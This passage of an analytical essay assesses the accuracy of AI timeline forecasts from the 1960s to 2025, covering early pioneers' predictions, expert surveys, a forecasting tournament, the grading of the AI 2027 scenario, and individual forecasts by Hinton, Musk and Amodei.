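| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" | Probably before 2001 |
| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take 10 years |

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He estimated that the machine he forecast for 1978 would cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Between 1962 and 1970 he moved his central date 16 years later. The range he gave in 1970 ended in 2004, and no such machine existed by then.

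Minsky predicted that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". His forecast is harder to score because a generation has no fixed length, but it had clearly not come true by the late 1990s.

Simon's forecast is the most quoted of the six, usually without its context. He added that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was forecasting human-level intelligence. I think he still may have been, because machines could be better at every job and still leave work for people. If a machine can write ten reports or dig two ditches in a day, and a person can write one report or dig one ditch, the machine's owner does well to use it for reports and hire the person to dig. Simon could therefore have expected people to have plenty of work in 1980 and also meant literally that machines would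 be capable of all of it, in which case he was wrong.

Others were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily important thinking on their own until 1980. He thought that left about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

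Most early publications in the field gave no date for the arrival of general machine intelligence. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the famous forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

### The survey of 1972

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought comes from a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Donald Michie, who had bet against David Levy, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). He admitted that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

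The poll asked how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Michie printed the answers only as a graph, but Muehlhauser gives percentages from a table that Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) published in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*:

- 27% said 20 years or less.
- 32% said between 20 and 50 years.
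- 42% said more than 50 years.

The percentages add up to 101% because of rounding. The median answer falls in the middle group, between 1992 and 2022. *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, treats the answers as points instead of ranges, which puts the median at 50 years. The form apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so a respondent who expected 35 had to round up or down.

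Either way, this group was much more cautious than Simon, Minsky and Good. The 27% had been proved wrong by 1992, but the 42% who expected to wait more than 50 years were predicting a date after 2022, so their forecast could not have proved too early by then. The poll also covered the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

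### A forecast Minsky said he never made

In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", and that a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought Minsky a little hasty and asked for 15 years.

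Minsky denied saying it. Two histories of AI report that he wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computers during Darrach's visit and never showed him anything. The article also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months unaided, though the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. It misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

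This is good evidence against Darrach, but it does not settle what Minsky believed. Muehlhauser asked whether anyone still had a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest sources Muehlhauser found for this view date from 1981 for Minsky and 1977 for McCarthy. Minsky's undisputed 1967 forecast was also optimistic, but its timescale was "within a generation", compared with "three to eight years" in the *Life* quotation. Readers who rely on *Life* will overestimate the error of one of the field's founders by decades.

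The first paper to score AI forecasts in bulk cites Darrach's article in its opening paragraph as an example of the belief that AI would arrive soon. Its dataset also has an entry under Darrach's name.

### Ninety-five forecasts in a spreadsheet

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of AI, by which Armstrong and Sotala meant a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's.

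To compare them, Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" became 2032.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- If the forecast was about a machine somewhat below human level, or far above it, he used the date without adjusting it.

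These rules are reasonable, but a small change in wording can shift the date by decades. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years". If both were said in 2000, Armstrong's rules might give 2100 for the first and 2050 for the second, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

The forecasts often differed from one another by fifty years, and seven gave dates after 2100. Even without those seven, the dates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 26 years, according to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014).

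Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at forecasting AI than non-experts, and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

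### The misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. The published spreadsheet had a column for how each forecaster had reached the forecast, with eight possible entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". It had no column for experts, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out. The spreadsheet labelled 62 forecasts "expert authority", exactly the number of supposed experts.

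The label "expert" seems to have covered both experts who relied on their own intuition and outsiders who relied on what experts told them. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was therefore in the non-expert group, while Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was in the expert group. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and two others appeared in both groups, which made the groups look alike.

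In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake. A misunderstanding about what his coded data meant had led to a false conclusion in the 2012 paper. The 2014 paper repeats the comparison.

Armstrong redid the analysis on an edited version of the data, with the forecasters sorted by the work they did. AGI researchers are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

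| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People outside the field were the most sceptical, and researchers working on general intelligence were among the most hopeful, perhaps because hopeful people choose that work. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the outsiders. The tendency is weak among ordinary AI researchers, since nearly as many of them named dates more than 75 years away. The twenty-year joke also has less support overall. In the original data, 36% of forecasts fell within a ten-year band, while in the edited data the same share covers about fifteen years.

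Sotala argued that the paper's broader conclusion still holds, and that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. Experts still disagree widely, many past forecasts have failed, and psychologists have found that people rarely become good at tasks like this one. The disagreement is the best of these arguments, because forecasts fifty years apart cannot both be nearly right. But it shows only that many experts must be wrong, not that they know no more than outsiders, which was the striking part of the original claim.

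### Who the forecasters were

AI Impacts cut the dataset from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results recorded as one person's forecast, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that did not concern general AI. It also added a few forecasts the collectors had missed.

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 by who had made them:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
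- Eighteen came from a close group of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded with people who did.
- Twenty-three came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

These add up to 46, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, but the total leaves only 19.) Kruel's interviewees included the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but also a historian and a mathematician. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website where most of the interviews appeared, and it also paid for the collection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was among the mailing-list futurists. Muehlhauser thinks that collectors with different friends might have found quite different forecasts.

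Forecasts by eighteen people who read one another's messages for years aren't independent, so they shouldn't be counted as eighteen separate expert opinions. The edited data contain only 16 forecasts made by ordinary AI researchers from 2000 onward. Their median date was 2051, compared with 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers. People who volunteer a forecast also differ from people who answer a questionnaire, and AI Impacts found that surveys of similar groups gave dates roughly a decade later than volunteered forecasts.

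The dataset also has a large gap between 1971 and 1992, with only three forecasts, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power. Yet AI boomed in the early 1980s, and people often cite those years as a second round of failed promises about human-level machines, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The term "AI winter" came from researchers who warned in 1984, near the height of the boom, that expectations were too high.

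### Why Armstrong and colleagues preferred models

The 2014 paper defines a prediction as any statement about future AI that could turn out to be false, and sorts predictions into four types. Timelines are predictions of when something will happen. Scenarios are predictions of what will follow if a condition holds, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap to copy. Plans are claims that a particular approach will work. The last type covers claims about the field or its problems, including claims that AI is impossible.

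It also distinguishes six ways of arriving at a prediction. Most of the examples here come from chess and Go, not from the paper.

| Method | What the forecaster does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Works out the result from known causes | Deep Thought's builders, from speed to depth to rating |
| Non-causal model | Extends a trend without explaining it | Levy's graph of chess ratings |
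| Outside view | Groups similar cases and expects the same again | Dreyfus on early success followed by disappointment |
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from general principles | Poe on chess and free will |
| Expert judgement | Relies on a specialist's feel for the field | Good's guess of 1978 |
| Non-expert judgement | Relies on an outsider's opinion | An astrophysicist's hundred years for Go |

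Armstrong and colleagues then examined five famous predictions, among them the Dartmouth proposal and Hubert Dreyfus's paper of 1965. They classified Dartmouth as a plan backed by expert judgement. Its organisers included people who had built computers, and the organisers had often made progress on hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it. They knew that machines could not solve problems just by searching every possibility. Armstrong and colleagues thought the proposal was badly wrong, but that an impartial reader in 1955 should have found it very credible. In their view, the organisers mistook their informal understanding of words such as "concept" for a sign that a formal description was within reach.

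That verdict is a little harsh. The proposal promised only a significant advance on one or more problems, which is vague enough that a generous judge might say the summer delivered it. But Armstrong and colleagues are right about what the organisers expected. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought.

Dreyfus had no training in the field, but the paper calls much of what he wrote "astoundingly prescient". He saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and he noticed that AI projects tended to begin with an easy success, make large claims and then stall. But he overgeneralized from this and wrongly concluded that digital computers were close to their limit. A reader in 1965 would have had good reasons to trust the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, but would have been worse off for doing so. Muehlhauser also found Dreyfus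 largely right. He guesses that after forty hours of study at the time he would have been closer to Shannon's caution than to Simon's optimism, though he admits that he reads Dreyfus with hindsight.

Armstrong and colleagues drew on research showing that experts judge best when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but somebody who predicts human-level AI may wait decades and gets only one result. In other fields, researchers have found that a simple formula based on an expert's own criteria often predicts better than the expert does. The assumptions in such a model are also explicit, so other people can test them one at a time.

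Armstrong and colleagues' main example was Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which made many predictions for 2009. They broke these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting anything that had come true by 2011. In 531 judgements, the volunteers rated statements true or weakly true 42% of the time, false or weakly false 46% of the time, and impossible to classify the rest of the time. Kurzweil had scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive for such specific predictions and credited his model, which extrapolated the steady growth of computing power. They trusted his judgement less because he had scored himself so generously.

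I find this only partly convincing. Nobody asked other forecasters to predict the same 172 things by intuition, so there is no score to compare with Kurzweil's. And he needed judgement as well as a trend line to turn forecasts of faster chips into predictions about daily life.

The paper explains when a model will fail. Some goals need only what it calls grind, meaning more work and money, which people can predict fairly well. Others need an insight that nobody has had yet. Chess turned out to need mostly grind, so extrapolation worked, but Go needed an insight. A forecaster who says that human-level AI will come when computers match the brain's processing power is assuming that grind is enough, and has to defend that assumption by judgement.

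### Were the early forecasts a reason to expect later dates?

People often argue that past forecasts predicted AI too early, so present ones must be too early as well. This argument holds only if past forecasts in general were too early, not just the famous ones, and present forecasters are making the same mistake.

The founders were more optimistic than later forecasters. All six forecasts from before 1980 in the edited dataset named a date less than 30 years away, the median for the whole set. If they had been typical of the set, the chance of that would have been about 1.6%. But the 1972 survey, which had 63 answers about when general machine intelligence would arrive, was no more optimistic than modern surveys. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares eleven surveys and ranks its median of 50 years as the third most distant. Later surveys commonly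 gave 20 to 40 years.

For the second condition, Armstrong and Sotala relied on the resemblance between the failed forecasts and the whole set. AI Impacts objected that this gets the inference backwards, because a forecast has to be short to have failed already. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, thirty people make forecasts, and each time ten of them say 10 years, ten say 20 and ten say 30. The forecasters never change their habits. At the end of 2010, with no AI in sight, 60 forecasts have failed:

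| Years ahead | Forecasts made | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 40 | 10 |

Half of the failed forecasts have a 10-year horizon, compared with a third of all forecasts. So when forecasters' habits stay the same, the failed forecasts have shorter horizons than the whole set. If the horizons are similar, as Armstrong and Sotala found, forecasters' habits have probably changed.

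AI Impacts also compared forecasts from before and after 2000 and found that they looked ahead by a similar number of years. That is better evidence that habits stayed the same, though most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another. A sensible forecaster could also name the same distance whatever the year. If the chance of somebody building such a machine were 3% every year, the median wait would always be about 23 years, because 0.97 multiplied by itself 23 times is roughly one half. A forecaster who knew this would be right to give a median of about 23 years in 1960, 1980 and 2000.

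The failed forecasts justify wider ranges of dates. They are also evidence against anyone who still infers general ability from a few early successes, as Simon did in 1957, but much weaker evidence against a forecaster who uses a different method.

The record can also mislead because, until an event happens, a forecast of its date can be proved too early but not too late. By the end of 1996, all the forecasts of a computer beating the world chess champion whose dates had passed had proved too early. Anyone who concluded that the remaining forecasts were also too early would have moved the 1989 chess survey's median of about 2000 to a later date, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

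## 2016–2026: forecasts whose results are now known

Since 2016, forecasters have also predicted many smaller steps than general machine intelligence, such as a program writing a school essay or reaching gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest. Many of those results are now known, though it is too early to judge whether 2040 is a good forecast for general machine intelligence. Some forecasters gave probabilities as well as dates, so readers can also check whether they were too confident or not confident enough.

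### Thirty-two milestones

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. She asked them to name the year by which they thought AI had an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, and 352 of them, about one in five, replied. The writer Scott Alexander checked the median answers in June 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and was astonished at how accurate they were. The researchers had expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, and that year the program Pluribus beat professionals who included a former champion. They had expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023, and by then ChatGPT could.

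Alexander counted six milestones that arrived earlier than expected and six that arrived later. But the dates in his table show six early, two on time and eight late, though three of the late ones were late by a year or less. His tables are also inconsistent about whether AI could already transcribe speech as well as a person. Still, a different check supports his general verdict. The researchers gave 11 of the milestones a date of 2023 or earlier, and AI had reached five of those by June 2023, about the half one would expect if the median dates were good.

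AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did.

Some of these milestones had been reached before the survey began. Respondents expected a championship-level poker program in 2027, unaware that Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. Perhaps being asked about something already done confused them. But ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

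Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who thinks a task is hard but not hopeless may always answer "six years", which means 2022 in the first survey and 2028 in the second. If a machine does the task in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five. Between the surveys, the dates moved later by a median of three years, halfway between the zero expected if people kept the same date and the six expected if they kept the same number of years. If he is right, the first group's success was partly luck.

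The 2022 respondents also did poorly at predicting which tasks AI would do first. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI did the tasks was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected the video game Angry Birds to come first, but in June 2023 AI still hadn't beaten the best human players at it.

### Every task or every occupation

The surveys also include two questions about when machines will be able to do everything. One is when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Respondents have always put the second date at least 50 years after the first, although it should be no later, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

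| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The table's first date for tasks in the 2022 survey comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues imply 2060 instead. The way analysts combine the answers can make a much larger difference. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for all occupations. The table's date of 2138, 122 years away, comes from merging the respondents' probabilities into one curve. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How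 should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the answers to the two questions and showing how widely the respondents disagree.

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. The answers were more than 18 months old by then, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, points out. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers and those companies publish less than they used to.

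The forecast date for machines being able to do every task has moved earlier in each new survey, by two, twelve and then five years. A forecaster who had used all the available evidence would have no reason to expect the next revision to be earlier rather than later. Three moves in the same direction could easily be chance, and each survey had a different group of respondents. But the 2022 forecasts for single tasks were too late, so it's reasonable to suspect that the early surveys' dates for every task were too late as well.

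### Scoring a probability

Giving only the date by which an event has an even chance of happening is a crude forecast. A forecaster who gives probabilities for many events reveals more, and others can check whether the forecaster is well calibrated. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

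(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25, whatever happens.

Suppose ten events might happen and three of them do. Three forecasters give these probabilities:

| Forecaster | The three that happened | The seven that did not | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
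| Ben | 90% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Cara | 5% | 5% | 0.27 |

Ann's score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10. She is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, so Ben scores far better even though he was a little too cautious. Cara leaned the right way on seven of the ten events but still did worse than a person who always says 50%, because she was very confident about the three she got wrong.

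### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and four of those 38 concerned AI tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI on all four.

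The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier scores on the question are 0.84 (0.914²) and 0.95 (0.977²), where 1 is the worst possible.

One such miss doesn't prove bad calibration, since events given a 2.3% chance should happen about 2% of the time. But the other three AI results also beat expectations. On average, the superforecasters had given the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. If the outcomes were unrelated and the superforecasters well calibrated, all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries. But they were closely related, since the same improvements in language models helped with all of them, so the participants probably made one big mistake rather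 than four separate ones.

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public.

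However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

The organisers had also hoped that short-term results would show whose long-term views to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists worried more than the superforecasters about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The short-term results have not settled the disagreement, as the Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term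 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

### One year ahead

Forecasts made only a year ahead had quite different results. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict that year's progress in AI, and 421 replied. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reports their median forecasts in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

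The survey covered five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test problems. Two forecasts were almost exactly right. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld, which tests computer use (forecast 60%, result 72.6%), and for Cybench, which tests cybersecurity (forecast 62%, result 82%). The forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems (forecast 88%, result 80.9%).

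Epoch read the reasons a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend and said only that the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous.

The same people did worse on other subjects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Their forecast was low partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many said they expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

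Three more questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risks from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3, or 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge calibration.

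People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than other forecasters did, but were about as accurate. Someone can expect fast progress on tests and still think general ability is decades away if they doubt that the tests measure it.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo. His colleague Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that they had accepted a less likely story in exchange for more detail. The dates in it are therefore not all the group's best guesses.

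In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the next five years that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as almost entirely right, although Alexander, who writes that blog, also worked on the new scenario. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not come.

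Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 in February 2026. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with how fast the scenario said it would. If a score should have risen 20 points in a year and rose 13, for example, the pace is 65%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%.

That number depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first. Averaging the individual predictions gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. The results behind it were very uneven:

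- SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, when the scenario had leading companies at that level in June.
- The length of programming task that AI can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central projection. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had actually published, which contained an error.
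- AI's contribution to the speed of research was well behind.

The last result arose partly because the group overestimated in April 2025 how much AI was already speeding up research. It had not seen a METR experiment in which open-source programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project explained in a reply to readers that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore close to its original assumption for the start of the year. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders said that revenue was now further ahead of the forecast and that the valuation was about on track.

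The graders also judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. These judgments are harder to trust, because the graders were grading their own predictions and much of the wording was vague. One reader complained that a prediction of "frequently" updated models could mean almost anything. The graders did admit some failures, including the scenario's prediction that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead. They thought the real lead was two months at most.

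At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's jump from automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected the growth of computing power to slow. The calculation assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about the pace. The graders could not test that assumption, because the most important events had not happened by the end of 2025.

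### Radiologists, robotaxis and code

The best-known failures come from individuals. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than they did within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Keenable's list *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* cites a 2025 assessment which found that hospitals still had radiologists, still needed more of them, and used AI as an aid.

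Hinton combined the prediction that a program would read scans better than a radiologist with the prediction that hospitals would then stop needing radiologists. A program might do very well on test images while hospitals still need radiologists to talk to doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. His advice to stop training radiologists therefore did not follow from the first prediction, however well the programs read scans.

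In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Other companies carried passengers in driverless cars, but only in limited areas. A car that can handle most journeys is not ready to drive alone if it fails dangerously on a few.

A forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is harder to score. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such claims, marks this "False in the relevant sense". Keenable's list also counts it as a failure, citing public estimates from major companies of about 25% to 30%. That autumn, Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

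The dispute is over which code he meant and how to measure it. He did not limit the claim to his own company when he made it, so it most naturally refers to code in general, and in that sense he was wrong. His defence shows at most that a narrower forecast would have been more accurate. Counting lines also favours him, because a programmer may spend a day deciding what a program should do and then have AI write all the code. The reviewer also rejects line counts as a measure but gives no reason.

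Lists like these make forecasters look more foolish than they are. Of the 23 people on Keenable's list, all but Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted computer chess, expected something too soon, but the list contains only forecasts that failed by a deadline. The yearly review also includes successes. Of its 12 forecasts about 2025, ten failed, and nine of those expected too much. But according to the review, people who expect nothing dramatic in the next year rarely say so. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, was an exception. He correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four tasks from a list of difficult ones by the end of 2025.

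### Whether narrow forecasts go wrong differently

The table puts the main cases together. "Too slow" means that the forecaster expected less than happened, and "too fast" means the opposite.

| Made | Who and how | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts, median of 352 researchers surveyed | Even chance of championship poker by 2019 | 2019 | None |
| 2022 | AI Impacts, median of 738 researchers surveyed | Even chance of a history essay by 2025 | 2023 | Too slow |
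| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute, tournament with 169 people | Result on MATH, competition problems: experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Happened | Too slow |
| 2022 | The same | Result on MMLU, exam questions: 25% and 7.2% | Happened | Too slow |
| 2022 | The same | Result on QuALITY, questions on long texts: 43.5% and 20.1% | Happened | Too slow |
| 2022 | The same | Olympiad gold by 2025: 8.6% and 2.3% | Happened | Too slow |
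| About January 2025 | AI Digest, median of 421 volunteers | 62% on Cybench | 82% | Too slow |
| About January 2025 | The same | 88% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | Too fast |
| About January 2025 | The same | $16 billion in revenue | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| April 2025 | AI 2027, scenario | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| April 2025 | The same | $18 billion in revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
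| 2016 | Hinton, own judgement, no probability | AI better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Radiologists still in demand in 2025 | Too fast |
| 2019 | Musk, own judgement, no probability | A million robotaxis in 2020 | None | Too fast |
| 2025 | Amodei, own judgement, no probability | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Disputed | Too fast on the natural reading |
| 2025 | Marcus, own judgement, no probability | No system does more than four listed tasks | None did | None |

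Different people made the forecasts about AI on tests and the forecasts about AI in the world, which weakens the apparent pattern that people expect too little of it on tests and too much in the world. The tournament and the surveys asked everyone the same questions and recorded every answer, while journalists and bloggers remember an individual's forecast because it was bold. Individuals can also greatly overestimate AI's test scores. One person in the yearly review expected AI to score 75% on a difficult exam by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.

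The survey of 421 people allows a fairer comparison because the same people predicted both benchmark scores and other outcomes. They were closer on the benchmarks than on revenue or public opinion, but their forecasts outside the benchmarks were too high in some cases and too low in others. With a benchmark, forecasters can extrapolate from several earlier scores and check their forecast against a clear result. Benchmark scores may still be a misleading guide to ability, partly because some benchmarks contain flawed questions.

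Both groups that predicted revenue in 2025 underestimated it, while Hinton and Musk overestimated how far machines would take over whole jobs. A company can start paying for a tool that does half of a task and keep the employee who does the rest, so revenue can grow quickly long before anyone loses a job. Five or six cases can't establish a rule, but this explanation fits them better than a general tendency to overestimate AI's economic effects.

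AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people are scored on their predictions, had settled 1,373 yes-or-no questions when Alexander wrote, 56 of them about AI. Its forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 points on AI. He calls the second margin about half the first, but it is about 70%. The 56 AI questions may also have happened to be harder than the others.

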